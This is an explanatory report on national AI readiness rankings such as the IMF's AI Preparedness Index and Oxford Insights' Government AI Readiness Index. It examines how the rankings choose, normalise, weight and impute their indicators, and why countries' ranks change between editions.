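# How much national AI readiness rankings tell us

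## What AI readiness rankings are and how they are made

An AI readiness ranking orders countries by how well placed they are to develop, use or govern artificial intelligence (AI). The order comes from a composite index, a single score that a publisher makes by combining several statistics. These statistics, called indicators, include measures such as internet users per 100 people and the share of graduates who studied science and engineering. Most publishers group their indicators into pillars, such as infrastructure and skills, and average each pillar before computing the overall score.

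The technique is older than AI policy. In 1990 the United Nations introduced the Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income, and a Technology Achievement Index later did something similar for technology, as Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues recount in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024). Like those earlier indices, AI indices try to measure something that nobody can observe directly. Each publisher has to decide what counts as a sign of readiness, and different publishers decide differently.

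### The main indices and their publishers

Staff of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) built the *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)*, which covers 174 economies. It has four pillars: digital infrastructure; skills and labour market policy; innovation and openness to trade and capital; and regulation and ethics. It measures the conditions for adopting AI, not who leads in inventing it. The IMF lists policymakers, journalists, academics, think tanks and consulting firms among the index's users, but advises them not to use the scores for ranking.

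The newest AIPI scores are for 2023. The last revision, in December 2024, only withdrew the scores of nine economies with too little data, including Taiwan and Uzbekistan. An appendix from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) that cites research from 2026 still charts the 2023 figures. The IMF's *The Race for AI-Ready Workers* (2026) presents a newer Skill Readiness Index, but that is a separate measure of workers' skills and does not update the AIPI.

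Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, publishes the Government AI Readiness Index, mainly for governments. The newest edition is the eighth, dated 2025. In it, Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) ask, "To what extent can a government harness AI to benefit the public?" The firm issued one version of this edition in December 2025 and replaced it in January 2026, so readers who cite it need to check the month on the cover. China ranked sixth in the first version, according to *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (Cruz, 2025), and eighth in the second. At the end of October 2026, the firm's website still listed the 2025 edition as the latest, although in August the firm had invited governments to submit evidence for the index. The firm also consults for some of the governments it scores, including those of Bulgaria and Kenya.

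Tortoise Media, a British news company, compiles the Global AI Index, which compares countries on implementation, innovation and investment. It uses by far the most indicators of the four rankings, and some, such as total public spending on research and development, are not specific to AI.

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) runs the Global AI Vibrancy Tool, an interactive site for policymakers, businesses, researchers and the public. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) describes the November 2025 release, which has data up to 2024 and fewer indicators than before. AI Spectrum India's *India ranks third in Global AI Vibrancy Index* reports that the number of indicators fell from 42 to 23, grouped into seven pillars. An update is due by the end of 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *The AI Index 2026 Annual Report* (2026).

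| Index | Publisher | Countries | Indicators | Pillars | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Preparedness Index | IMF | 174 | 29 | 4 | IMF |
| Government AI Readiness Index 2025 | Oxford Insights | 195 | 69 | 6 | Iida and colleagues |
| Global AI Index | Tortoise Media | 83 | 122 | 3 | Fattorini and colleagues |
| Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025 | Stanford HAI | 36 | 23 | 7 | Stanford HAI; AI Spectrum India |

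The indicator counts are only roughly comparable. Some publishers count a figure and its per-person version as two indicators, as Fattorini and colleagues point out, and others count them as one.

There are many more of these indices. Puerta Pereira (2025), in *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes*, reviews nine, including the Global Index on Responsible AI, which scores countries on how far they protect human rights and ethical standards in their use of AI. The AGILE Index, led by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, compares how countries govern AI. A Chinese state institute and Peking University score 46 countries on 41 indicators of AI innovation, as 刘 (2026) reported in *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布*, an article in the newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*. IMD, a Swiss business school, published its *World Digital and AI Ranking 2026* (2026) in November. WITSA (2026), an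 alliance of technology industry associations, announced an index of 128 economies, but it measures 105 of them and only tracks the other 23.

### Who uses the rankings

By 2023 many governments had made rising in the rankings a policy goal, according to Chatham House (2023), the British foreign affairs institute, which considered the indices an imperfect scorecard of national progress. When the IMF put the AIPI on a public dashboard in June 2024, for example, the Indian government's AI portal, IndiaAI, reported it as a league table in *IMF's new AI Preparedness Index tracks 174 economies including India*, with India 72nd, Sri Lanka 92nd and Bangladesh 113th. The Center for Analysis of Economic Reforms and Communication (2026), an Azerbaijani state body, responded to the Oxford Insights release with a commentary on national preparedness for AI.

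Lenders read the scores too. Export Finance Australia, the country's export credit agency, which finances and insures exporters, covered the AIPI in its country-risk bulletin of July 2024. The item, *Global — Advanced economies lead the way in AI preparedness*, reported that advanced economies tend to be better equipped to gain from AI and to manage its risks. Publishing a score in a risk bulletin is very different from refusing a loan because of it. But readers may trust a score more when it appears beside a country's debt and growth figures, and whether it deserves that trust is an empirical question.

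*Are We Ready for AI?*, a technical note from the Inter-American Development Bank, says that readiness indices influence national strategies and international development priorities, and warns that countries may "invest for the index". If publishing a strategy document and training engineers both raise a country's score, a ministry will be tempted to publish the document because it is faster and cheaper.

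### From a concept to a rank

The standard manual for making these rankings is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Fattorini and colleagues, who drew on OECD guidance when they built Stanford's tool, report that the handbook stresses a coherent theoretical structure, careful selection and transformation of data, and robustness checks. The publisher of a ranking defines a concept, chooses indicators, fills gaps in the data, then normalises, weights and combines the indicators to produce the final order. A competent colleague might choose differently at every stage.

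The makers of a ranking first decide what to measure, and the rest of the method depends on that choice. Stanford's ranking measures vibrancy, meaning how much AI work goes on in a country and how much effect it has there. The IMF's AI Preparedness Index (AIPI) measures whether an economy could absorb AI invented elsewhere. Oxford Insights measures what a government can do with AI for its public. China comes second in Stanford's ranking, eighth in Oxford Insights' and 31st on the AIPI. The rankings use data from different years, which explains some of that spread, but probably not much of it.

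After defining readiness, the publisher chooses indicators, which are measurable proxies that should rise and fall with it. The IMF's 29 indicators include postal reliability, because a good postal service needs advanced logistics, digital technology and skilled workers, all of which AI adoption also needs. This reasoning is sensible, but the indicator would work about as well in an index of readiness for online shopping.

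Some data are missing, especially for poorer countries, which tend to publish fewer statistics. A publisher can drop a country, estimate the missing figure from earlier years or similar countries, or average whatever is available. IMF staff withhold a pillar score only when a country has fewer than 25 percent of the variables in that pillar. Digital infrastructure has ten indicators on the IMF's list, so three would be enough for a score. Averaging the available data implicitly assumes that the country's scores on the missing indicators would match its average on the rest.

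Indicators also come in different units, and nobody can sensibly add telephone lines per 100 people to a tariff rate. Normalisation puts them all on one scale. The IMF uses the min-max method:

normalised score = (x − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Here x is the country's figure, and the lowest and highest figures come from the full sample of countries. For example, if the lowest country has 10 internet users per 100 people, the highest has 100 and the country being scored has 73, its score is (73 − 10) / (100 − 10) = 63/90 = 0.70. Scores range from 0 for the worst performer to 1 for the best. When a lower figure is better, as with the cost of internet access, the publisher reverses the scale.

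Because the score is relative, a country's score can change even when its own figure doesn't. If the lowest country rises from 10 users to 20, the score of the country with 73 drops to 53/80, or 0.66. One extreme country can also push the scores of all the others close together. If a small financial centre has 100,000 secure internet servers per million people and the lowest country has none, a country with 2,000 scores 0.02. If the financial centre is left out and the next highest figure is 10,000, the same country scores 0.20.

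Next the publisher sets nominal weights, the multipliers that the formula gives to indicators and pillars. The IMF gives each of its four pillars a quarter, while Stanford takes its default weights from an expert panel and lets users change them. The publisher then aggregates the scores, nearly always with some kind of average. An average allows compensation, which means that a high score on one pillar makes up for a low score on another. For example, a country with pillar scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2 averages 0.55, and so does a country with 0.6, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5. If the pillar on which the first country scores 0.2 is electricity or the rule of law, the two countries are probably not equally ready for AI.

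A ranking orders countries by score but doesn't show the distances between them, so a reader who sees only the positions can badly misjudge the gaps. 刘 reports that on the Chinese innovation index, the United States scores 78.44 out of 100, China 60.49, and the third country 20.5 points less than China, so countries one place apart differ by about 18 points or more. IndiaAI reports AIPI scores of 0.49 for India and 0.43 for Sri Lanka. The two countries are 20 places apart, but their scores differ by only 6% of the scale.

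### What it means for a score to be valid

How good an index is depends on what someone wants from it, and measurement researchers have a different name for each demand.

Construct validity is how well a score measures the quality it is named after. An index of government readiness would lack it if its scores mainly reflected how many policy documents each ministry had put online in English.

Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts a later outcome that the publisher did not use to build the score. The 2023 scores would have some predictive validity if countries with high scores that year went on to use more AI in 2026 than countries with low scores.

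Incremental validity is how much a score improves a forecast that already uses simpler facts, such as income per person. A readiness score could predict AI use very well and still have no incremental validity if a list of countries by income predicted it equally well.

Tests of all three rely on correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two measures move together. At 1 the points on a graph lie exactly on a rising straight line, at −1 they lie exactly on a falling one, and at 0 there is no straight-line relation. If four countries have readiness scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and 20, 10, 30 and 40 percent of their adults use AI, the correlation is 0.8. Use mostly rises with readiness, but it is lower in the second country than in the first. Researchers who care more about positions than scores run the same calculation on the ranks, which gives a rank correlation.

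R-squared measures how much the index reduces the error in predicting each country's figure. Without the index, the best single guess for every country is the average, 25 percent. Those guesses miss by 5, 15, 5 and 15 points, and the squares of the misses add up to 500. The straight line that best fits the four points predicts 13, 21, 29 and 37 percent, and its squared misses add up to 180. The line removes 320 of the original 500, or 64 percent, so R-squared is 0.64. With a single predictor, R-squared is the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation.

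R-squared can also measure incremental validity. If income alone predicts AI use with an R-squared of 0.70, and adding a readiness score raises it to 0.72, the score's incremental validity is 0.02. The score could still have a correlation of 0.8 with AI use on its own, because rich countries have more broadband, more graduates and more of most other things these indices measure, and they may use more AI for reasons that have little to do with any of them.

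It makes sense to test how a ranking is built before comparing it with anything else, because a fault in the data or the formula can spoil every later comparison. The first tests examine what the index measures, then its data, then its formula and weights, and then how far countries move when those choices change. The next tests compare the index with other indices, and then with income and internet access. The last tests compare the scores with how much AI people and firms in each country later used, and with how growth, jobs and resilience to crises turned out.

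## Deciding what an index measures

A quick way to check whether an index fits its name is to cover the title, read the list of indicators and guess what the index measures. Most people would guess correctly from AI patents, AI start-ups and AI conference papers, but mobile subscriptions, tariffs and years of schooling could belong to almost any index of economic development. Tariffs and schooling may well matter for AI, so a wrong guess doesn't prove that the index is bad. But the publisher then has to explain how each indicator bears on AI, and readers can check the explanation. Readers also need to know who has to be ready, and for what.

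### Four meanings of readiness

Chatham House described AI readiness as an ambiguous concept that publishers gauge with inconsistent proxies. Much of the ambiguity comes from using one word for four capacities:

- The capacity to build AI depends on researchers, capital and computing power.
- The capacity to use AI depends on whether ordinary firms and people can put to work what someone else has built.
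- The capacity of government to use AI depends on the data, staff and purchasing rules of tax offices, hospitals and ministries.
- The capacity to absorb AI's effects on workers depends on whether people who lose their jobs can retrain, move or live on benefits in the meantime.

*Are We Ready for AI?* separates the capacity to adopt AI from the capacity to adapt to it, and a country can have one without the other. Its example is a hypothetical nation with excellent digital infrastructure and capable officials, but rigid labour markets and weak social protection. That nation would use AI early but handle the resulting layoffs badly.

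The four main indices cover these capacities unevenly:

| Index | Building AI | Using AI | Government use | Effects on workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Preparedness Index | Slightly | Mainly | Slightly | Slightly |
| Government AI Readiness Index 2025 | Partly | Partly | Mainly | Partly |
| Global AI Index | Mainly | Partly | No | No |
| Global AI Vibrancy Tool | Mainly | Slightly | No | No |

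Stanford's tool is the easiest to categorize. Its 2024 edition counted machine learning models, patents, newly funded AI companies and supercomputers, and Puerta Pereira classifies it as a measure of the supply of AI. Tortoise's Global AI Index also focuses more on building AI, with indicators on AI scientists, chip manufacturing and start-ups. Its section on government strategy covers spending commitments and plans, not whether officials use AI at work.

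Until 2024 Oxford Insights measured one capacity, how ready governments were to use AI in public services. The 2025 edition addresses a broader question, and its pillars touch all four capacities, so a middling overall score is harder to interpret. Kenya, for example, ranks 68th overall. In the pillar scores Iida and colleagues publish, it has 71 out of 100 for resilience, the 18th best in the world, and 39 for AI infrastructure. Someone deciding whether to work with the Kenyan government would learn more from those two scores than from the overall rank.

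The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* describes a narrower measure of government use, a set of survey questions on how well central governments are prepared to use AI. The questions cover strategies and ethical oversight, but also how far governments already use AI in their operations, policymaking and public services.

The AIPI is harder to classify, but it is mainly an index of the capacity to use AI. *Gen-AI* (2024), the IMF staff paper that introduced it, presents two improvements on earlier indices such as Oxford Insights': a focus on adopting AI rather than inventing it, and indicators of how well a country can help workers through the change. *Are We Ready for AI?* emphasizes the second, describing the AIPI as having "a laser focus on resilience". But only two of the index's 29 indicators, retraining policies and social protection, deal directly with helping workers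 whom AI displaces, and together they carry about 4.5 percent of the nominal weight. Adding workers' mobility within the country brings the figure to about 7 percent.

### Total size and intensity

An index can also measure how much of something a country has in total, or how much it has relative to its population or economy. Suppose one country has a billion people and 20,000 AI researchers, and another has five million people and 1,000 researchers. The large country has 20 times as many researchers, but the small one has ten times as many per million people (200 compared with 20).

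Whether an index should use national totals or averages per person depends on the capacity it is meant to measure. Training a leading AI model takes a great many chips and specialists in one organisation, and a small country can have a high average per person and still have too few. The average is more useful for judging whether a typical clinic or shop can use AI, where the total helps very little.

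Tortoise calls the two measures scale and intensity and combines them in its final score. A middling score can therefore belong to a large country with little AI activity for its size or to a small one with a lot. Oxford Insights mixed the two measures within individual parts of its index. Its 2024 edition measured the maturity of a country's technology sector partly by the number of AI unicorns (private start-ups worth over a billion dollars) and partly by trade in computer services per person.

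All but one of the AIPI's indicators are rates, shares or ratings, so a country gains almost nothing from being large. This must be partly why China ranks so much lower on the AIPI than in Stanford's ranking, where totals such as private investment count.

Totals also have a weakness, because they depend on what counts as one unit. Chatham House pointed out that a count of "AI players" treats a leading research university the same as a small venture. A count of AI services may likewise give equal weight to a large search engine running on the latest language technology and city council software that uses a decades-old algorithm.

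### The 29 indicators of the AIPI

The IMF labels every AIPI indicator by data type and explains why it is included, which makes the index unusually easy to check.

| Group | Indicators | Number | Opinion surveys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone and internet access | Internet users, fixed telephone lines, mobile subscribers, fixed broadband, wireless broadband, cost of access, secure servers | 7 | 0 |
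| Online commerce and public services | Postal reliability, mobile payments, online government services | 3 | 2 |
| Education and skills | Schooling and literacy, education spending, graduates' skills, digital skills, science and engineering graduates, women's share of those graduates | 6 | 1 |
| Labour market | Wage flexibility, link between pay and productivity, internal mobility, retraining policies, social protection | 5 | 4 |
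| Research and finance | Research spending, frontier technology research, credit to the private sector | 3 | 0 |
| Openness | Tariffs, other trade barriers, free movement of capital and people | 3 | 1 |
| Law and government | Adaptability of the law to digital business, government effectiveness and accountability | 2 | 2 |

Only one of the 29 indicators, frontier technology research, mentions AI. It is based on numbers of scientific publications and patents, so it measures invention, although the index is meant to measure adoption. The other 28 describe general conditions, and 15 of them are about telephone and internet access, schooling and skills, or the quality of law and government.

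Most of the access indicators are easy to defend, because people reach AI services through the internet. Internet users, mobile subscribers, the two kinds of broadband and the cost of access are all relevant, though they overlap. The case for counting secure servers is weaker. The IMF includes them because AI systems handle sensitive data, but the indicator counts servers inside the country, and a firm can rent secure ones abroad.

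Fixed telephone lines are the weakest indicator in the group. The IMF includes them on the grounds that they reflect the maturity of a country's communication infrastructure, "a foundation for advanced digital services". That was a good argument twenty-five years ago, but the list now includes fixed broadband too, so telephone lines mostly reward a country for a network it built long ago. A country that went straight to mobile phones loses points for skipping a stage it didn't need. *Are We Ready for AI?* similarly criticizes judging Norway and Nigeria by one framework when many people in poorer countries go online only by phone.

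The IMF counts postal reliability among its e-commerce indicators. It argues that e-commerce generates data for AI, encourages the building of data centres and shows how digital an economy is. The link from the post to AI therefore passes through online shopping and then data, and it gets weaker at each step. If a country improved only its post, its firms would hardly use more AI. Mobile payments are a better indicator because they show that people already trust a digital service with their money. Online government services are a reasonable indicator too, though mainly of government use of AI.

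Among the education indicators, digital skills are closest to what a worker needs for using AI. Schooling and literacy matter for almost any work. Education spending measures money, not learning, and the indicator for graduates' skills relies on opinion. The IMF counts science and engineering graduates because AI research and development needs them, so this indicator is again about building AI. It also includes women's share of those graduates, on the grounds that diversity can improve innovation and the ethics of AI. That may be true, but a country with very few such graduates can score well on this indicator if a large share of them are women.

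In the labour market group, countries score higher when individual firms set wages, because the IMF expects flexible pay to help firms adopt AI and attract talent. But the IMF also notes that centralised bargaining could promote retraining and protect workers' rights. Letting firms set wages may therefore make a country better able to use AI but less able to absorb its effects, and the formula counts only the ability to use it. The index includes the link between pay and productivity for a simpler reason, which is that workers will want to use AI if they share in what it earns.

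Research spending, credit, low trade barriers and free movement of capital and people should all help a country pay for or import nearly any technology, not just AI.

The regulation and ethics pillar fits its name worst. Neither of its two indicators concerns AI law or AI ethics. Passing a comprehensive AI law would not raise a country's score unless people also came to rate its legal system or government more highly. The description of one indicator, which makes up an eighth of the total score, has also changed. The staff paper first called it "overall governance", the IMF corrected the label to "government effectiveness" in March 2024, and the current documentation adds "voice and accountability".

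### What the IMF says the AIPI is for

The IMF labels ten of the 29 indicators as surveys of perceptions, and six of those come from the World Economic Forum. An eleventh, on the movement of capital and people, relies on expert judgement. The ten surveys are about a third of the indicators but carry about 45 percent of the nominal weight, because two of them, on law and government, make up a whole pillar.

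The IMF advises against ranking countries by the AIPI because of these opinion surveys. It wants the index to help people find areas for improvement "rather than being used for ranking purposes". This caution is reasonable, because respondents in Denmark and Peru will probably have different ideas of what counts as easy when asked how easily workers move around the country.

But the same worry applies to the use the IMF recommends. Min-max scores are relative, so finding a country's weak areas also means comparing it with other countries. If the answers are too subjective for a ranking, a ministry should be careful about basing a reform on them. The indicators from hard data suit this purpose better, because they can show a government that it has few broadband lines or expensive internet access without relying on anyone's impressions.

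The IMF also says that there is no internationally accepted statistical standard for such an index, and that the AIPI is unlikely to capture everything relevant. These caveats don't appear in the league tables that newspapers and government portals make from the scores.

### Points for a published strategy

The Oxford index has many more indicators that are specific to AI, but some of them only record whether a document exists. In the *Government AI Readiness Index 2023* (2023), the part called "Vision" was a single yes-or-no item on whether the country had a national AI strategy. According to Puerta Pereira's account of the 2024 edition, Vision still had one indicator and made up a quarter of one of three equally weighted pillars. A strategy was therefore worth up to 8.3 points out of 100. An older edition had only ten indicators, and Chatham House noted that it gave having a strategy as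 much weight as the national rate of internet use.

In 2023, New Zealand ranked 13th in the world for data and infrastructure but 49th overall, partly because it had neither a national AI strategy nor ethical guidelines for AI. The points it lost for lacking these documents had little to do with whether its public servants could use AI.

The 2025 edition replaced that single item with a pillar called Policy Capacity, which also covers resources and international cooperation. Australia, Egypt, Serbia and the United Kingdom have the full 100 points, while Japan has 70 and Switzerland 39. Colombia, Finland and Nigeria all have 80.5. Identical scores for such different countries suggest that researchers worked through a checklist. Iida and colleagues link Nigeria's good result to investment in AI, new policy documents and "a stated intention" to collaborate more with other countries. An intention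 is weak evidence of capacity, and a government that has chosen not to write a national plan may still be able to write one.

Oxford Insights defends its framework as normative, meaning that it covers what governments should think about to be ready. A good strategy can also coordinate ministries that would otherwise work against each other. On that reading, a high score shows that a government follows Oxford Insights' view of good practice, but not that it can deliver. Iida and colleagues themselves say that dedicated funding is still missing in many places. *Are We Ready for AI?* reports anecdotal evidence that several Latin American countries published strategies, often in English, to become more visible in such indices, even where the budgets for carrying them out were negligible.

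Publishers rely on documents, probably because few countries measure how many of their officials use AI, while a researcher can look for a strategy in any of 195 countries. An index that aims to be specific to AI and to cover the whole world will tend to consist mostly of things governments have announced.

### Indicators that reflect a quality and indicators that make it up

Publishers often defend an index by showing that its indicators agree with each other. Whether this agreement supports the index depends on how the indicators relate to the quality the index is meant to measure.

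A reflective indicator is a result of the quality being measured. A child's spelling ability, for example, affects every answer on a spelling test, so children who get one word right tend to get the others right too, and dropping one word changes little. A formative indicator is part of the quality being measured. A household's wealth, for example, consists of its savings, its house and its other property. A household can have savings without owning a house, and leaving out the house changes what "wealth" means.

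Researchers call the agreement among indicators internal consistency. On a spelling test, low consistency suggests that some of the words measure something else. For wealth, it isn't a fault, because a family can have a large house and no savings. High consistency doesn't validate a formative index such as wealth either, since the parts may rise together for some outside reason. For example, car ownership, dental care and foreign holidays are all more common in rich countries, so an index of the three would be very consistent, but it wouldn't be a sensible measure of AI readiness.

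This limits what the IMF's main robustness check can show. IMF staff rebuilt the AIPI by applying principal component analysis within each pillar and adding up the results. This method finds the weighted combination of indicators that captures the most variation in them. Staff found the results indistinguishable from the simple averages, which suggests that the choice between these two ways of combining the data hardly matters. The check can't show whether the index includes the right indicators, because it uses only the ones already chosen.

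The AIPI mixes the two kinds of indicator. Broadband is formative because people need a connection to use AI, so more of it makes a country readier. The IMF includes telephone lines and the post as signs of mature infrastructure, logistics and skills, so it uses them as reflective indicators. A government that uses the index to find areas for improvement has to know which kind each indicator is, because extending broadband would raise both its score and its readiness, whereas buying new postal vans might raise only its score.

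Data from outside the index provide better evidence. IMF staff compared each AIPI pillar with the share of workers employed in information and communications across 142 countries. They calculated the correlations separately for advanced, emerging and low-income economies, which removes some of the effect of national income. In low-income countries, infrastructure and skills correlated closely with the size of the digital sector. In advanced economies, regulation had the strongest correlation, followed by innovation and openness. The IMF finds this pattern intuitive, and it supports the view that the pillars are related to digital work. But telephone companies and software firms employed people long before modern AI, so the comparison tests readiness for a digital economy in general.

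### Whether general foundations are enough

The strongest argument for the AIPI's broad list is that AI, like electricity, is a general-purpose technology that most industries can use, so its use depends on conditions across the whole economy. The IMF based the index's pillars on research into how earlier technologies spread. It calls infrastructure and skills "foundational" because firms and workers need them to adopt AI at all, and innovation and regulation "second-generation" because they help a country get the most out of AI later.

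This is a good reason to include broadband and digital skills, but it doesn't justify every indicator on the list, and some general foundations are missing. No AIPI indicator covers electricity supply, computing power, or how well AI systems work in a country's languages. Also, if the same conditions prepare a country for online shopping, cloud computing and AI alike, then the AIPI measures digital and institutional development in general, and the "AI" in its name refers only to what the IMF hopes to learn from it.

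The OECD (2026) took the opposite approach with its OECD.AI Index, which tracks how far governments have carried out the organisation's recommendation on AI. The OECD says all 28 of the index's indicators are specific to AI, but the index covers only OECD member countries. Stanford's tool, also built on AI data, covers far fewer countries than the AIPI. For most poor countries, general indicators may be the only ones available.

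The IMF acknowledges that nobody yet knows which institutions an economy needs to use AI widely. Its list of conditions is a hypothesis based on earlier technologies, and AI may be different. The staff paper notes that generative AI, which produces text and images on request, has made AI much easier to use. People can use it by typing a question into a phone, without knowing how to code, yet coding is among the digital skills that count towards the score. If AI keeps getting easier to use, some conditions on the list will matter less for adopting it, while retraining and social protection could matter more.

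## Checking the data behind a score and a change in rank

Sensible indicators don't help if a country's figures are out of date, missing or estimated from its neighbours' figures, and the score doesn't show whether they are. Two countries can have the same AIPI score even if one has data for all 29 indicators and the other for barely a third of them. A rise in rank needs the same scrutiny, because a country that does nothing can still move when the publisher changes the index.

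### Tracing a score to its sources

Index publishers collect few figures themselves. The IMF took the AIPI's figures from eight institutions, including the World Bank and the Universal Postal Union, and its documentation links each indicator to a source. A reader who doubts a score can start with the pillar that looks most surprising and look up the country in each of its sources. The reader needs to know what year each figure is from and whether it is a count, an opinion or an estimate.

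For example, an eighth of the total AIPI score comes from an indicator on how well the law adapts to digital business. The IMF's link for this indicator leads to a World Bank data site, and the data there come from a World Economic Forum survey of business executives' opinions.

Oxford Insights takes many of its indicators from other indices, so tracing a figure to its original source takes more steps. Its *Government AI Readiness Index 2023* took its figure for companies' investment in emerging technology from the Network Readiness Index, which is also a composite index. For the 2024 edition, *Data Critique*, a UCLA review of the dataset, lists the World Economic Forum's survey of executives among the sources for the same part of the index. The investment figure may well have been based on executives' opinions in both years.

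Oxford Insights publishes its full dataset on its website. The IMF supplies the AIPI data on request. Its documentation doesn't list which indicators are missing for each country, so users who want to check this have to ask the IMF.

### Missing figures

On 23 December 2024 the IMF withdrew the overall scores of nine economies that each had almost no data for one pillar. An economy with less than the required 25 percent of the data for a pillar now loses its overall score as well as its score for that pillar.

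| Pillar with too little data | Economies |
|---|---|
| Innovation and economic integration | Afghanistan, Macao, Maldives, Puerto Rico, São Tomé and Príncipe, South Sudan, Uzbekistan |
| Human capital and labour market policies | Somalia |
| Digital infrastructure | Taiwan |

The innovation pillar has six indicators, so the seven economies in the first row had data for at most one of them. Before the revision, a single figure, such as a tariff rate, could have determined a quarter of a country's AIPI score. Taiwan isn't short of broadband, but it was missing infrastructure figures, probably because six of the ten infrastructure indicators come from the United Nations, and Taiwan isn't a member.

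The 25 percent rule is still lenient. An economy needs data for three indicators in each of the two larger pillars, two in innovation and one in regulation, so nine of the 29 indicators would be enough for an overall score.

Missing figures can change a country's score a lot. Suppose a country scores 0.9 on two openness indicators in the innovation pillar and has no data for the other four, on which it would have scored 0.2. Its published pillar score is 0.9, but with full data it would be 0.43. The missing data therefore raises its overall AIPI score by about 0.12, twice the gap between India and Sri Lanka, which are 20 places apart.

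Oxford Insights fills most gaps in its data with estimates, which statisticians call imputation. In the 2023 edition, it ranked only countries with data for more than half of the indicators. It replaced missing figures with the average for countries in the same region and income group. If those countries scored 20, 40 and 60, the missing score became 40. For indicators with only three possible scores, staff rounded the average to 0, 50 or 100, so a country could get 50 on an indicator for which it had no data.

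One such estimate changes a score little, but a country that only just passes the 50 percent rule has almost half its figures estimated from its neighbours' data. Three small Pacific states entered the index in 2023, and Oxford Insights said a considerable portion of their scores still depended on imputed data. The method can also make countries look more typical of their income group than they are, which matters when later testing whether readiness differs from wealth.

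For 11 countries the firm couldn't impute every gap, because their peer groups had no data either. These countries include the United States and Canada, which have only each other as peers.

In 2024 the 50 percent rule excluded seven countries: North Korea, Dominica, Micronesia, Monaco, Nauru, Palau and Tuvalu. The 2025 edition includes all seven, which accounts for the whole increase from 188 countries to 195. It has no methodology annex like the 2023 report's, so readers can't tell from the report how much of these countries' data is new and how much is estimated.

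Some of the pillar scores that Iida and colleagues publish look odd. On Development and Diffusion, which covers skills, the maturity of the AI sector and the spread of the technology, North Korea scores 33.8 and Argentina 32.1. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, scores 25.0 and Costa Rica 24.1. Sparse data seems a more likely explanation than a stronger AI sector in Tuvalu, though there may be a good reason for the scores.

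Missing data can also lower a country's rank. China came 20th in the 2019 edition, although its central and local governments were already using AI in public services. Miller and Stirling (2019), in *Government Artificial Intelligence Readiness Index 2019*, called this ranking "largely a result of missing data points". Six years later, Iida and colleagues still think that China's position understates its capabilities, partly because outsiders have little access to data on how it uses AI. China scores 49 points for Public Sector Adoption, below Kenya's 62.

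### The age of the figures

The IMF dates the AIPI to 2023, but its staff used the latest figure available for each indicator. The documentation links to a 2022 report for postal reliability and to 2021 data for tariffs. Education spending and the share of science graduates are ten-year averages. If a government raises education spending from 4 to 5 percent of GDP, the average rises by only 0.1 percentage points in the first year. The score therefore changes slowly after a new policy, which is reasonable because schools take years to change a workforce.

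The six indicators from the World Economic Forum are probably the oldest. The IMF gives no year for them, but five of its six links open World Bank charts set to 2017–2019, and the Forum suspended its competitiveness ranking, which used the same questions, after the 2019 edition. Oxford Insights' 2023 index also took its indicator of how well governments respond to change from the Forum's 2019 report. So the answers in the AIPI most likely date from 2019 or earlier, at least three years before the release of ChatGPT.

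Together these six indicators carry almost 24 percent of the AIPI's nominal weight. If the dates are right, a country that rewrote its digital business law in 2021 gained nothing from it in the 2023 index. The Forum's 2019 report covered only 141 economies, so some of the AIPI's 174 probably have no answers to these questions and get their whole regulation score from the indicator on government effectiveness.

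Old data is a particular problem when it records opinions. A telephone network changes slowly, but an election or a recession can shift executives' views of their government even if the law stays the same. Executives may also know little about how easily a farm worker or a cleaner can move to another region for a job. Surveys are still worth using because managers may notice what official records miss, such as a retraining programme that exists only on paper. But users need to know when the Forum asked the questions.

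Indexes on other subjects also rely on data that are updated infrequently. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Blavatnik Index of Public Administration*, which compares civil services, reports that only a few of its sources appear every year. Most of the movement between two annual editions of such an index comes from the few figures that are new.

### Reading a rise or a fall

Egypt rose from 65th of 188 countries in the 2024 Oxford index, with 55.6 points, to 51st of 195 in the 2025 edition, with 57.5. Middle East AI News' *Egypt ranks first in Africa for government AI readiness* reported that the communications minister, Amr Talaat, credited the rise to the government's policies, including a second national AI strategy. Kazakhstan rose 16 places to 60th. Digital Watch's *Kazakhstan climbs global AI readiness ranking* linked the rise to its digital infrastructure, its first comprehensive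 AI law and a new ministry for AI. These changes were real, and some may well have made the two governments readier.

But Oxford Insights rebuilt the index between the two editions. The index went from 40 indicators in three pillars to 69 in six, to match its broader question. A country that was strong on the new indicators could rise in the ranking without having done anything new.

To separate progress from redesign, a reader would need to know where Egypt would have ranked in 2024 under the 2025 method. If that rank were 57th, the redesign would account for eight of the 14 places Egypt gained (from 65th to 57th), and changes in the data would account for the other six (from 57th to 51st). If it were 48th, Egypt would have slipped three places under the same method, from 48th to 51st. Only Oxford Insights could work this out in full, and it might lack 2024 figures for some of the new indicators.

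The scores don't solve the problem, because Egypt's 55.6 and 57.5 come from different indexes and the 1.9-point difference between them has no clear meaning. Middle East AI News notes that only four of the top ten countries in the Middle East and Africa scored higher than in 2024. That may be because the new index is harder to score well on.

The seven extra countries, at least, had no effect on Egypt or Kazakhstan. The highest of them, Monaco, ranks 105th, far below both.

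These ranks come from the December version, which Oxford Insights replaced in January because it had "included incorrect scores and rankings". The table shows the ranks of six countries. Some of the 2024 ranks were worked out from the rises in rank that news outlets and governments reported.

| Country | 2024 edition | 2025 edition, December version | 2025 edition, January version |
|---|---|---|---|
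| China | 23 | 6 | 8 |
| South Korea | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| Ukraine | 54 | 40 | 41 |
| Egypt | 65 | 51 | 52 |
| Philippines | 56 | 49 | 43 |
| Kazakhstan | 76 | 60 | 58 |

The correction alone moved the Philippines up six places, nearly as many as the seven-place climb Cruz reported in December. The January report still says the country rose seven places, although its new rank implies a rise of 13. The correction also raised Egypt's score by at least 1.4 points, but Egypt dropped a place because other countries gained more.

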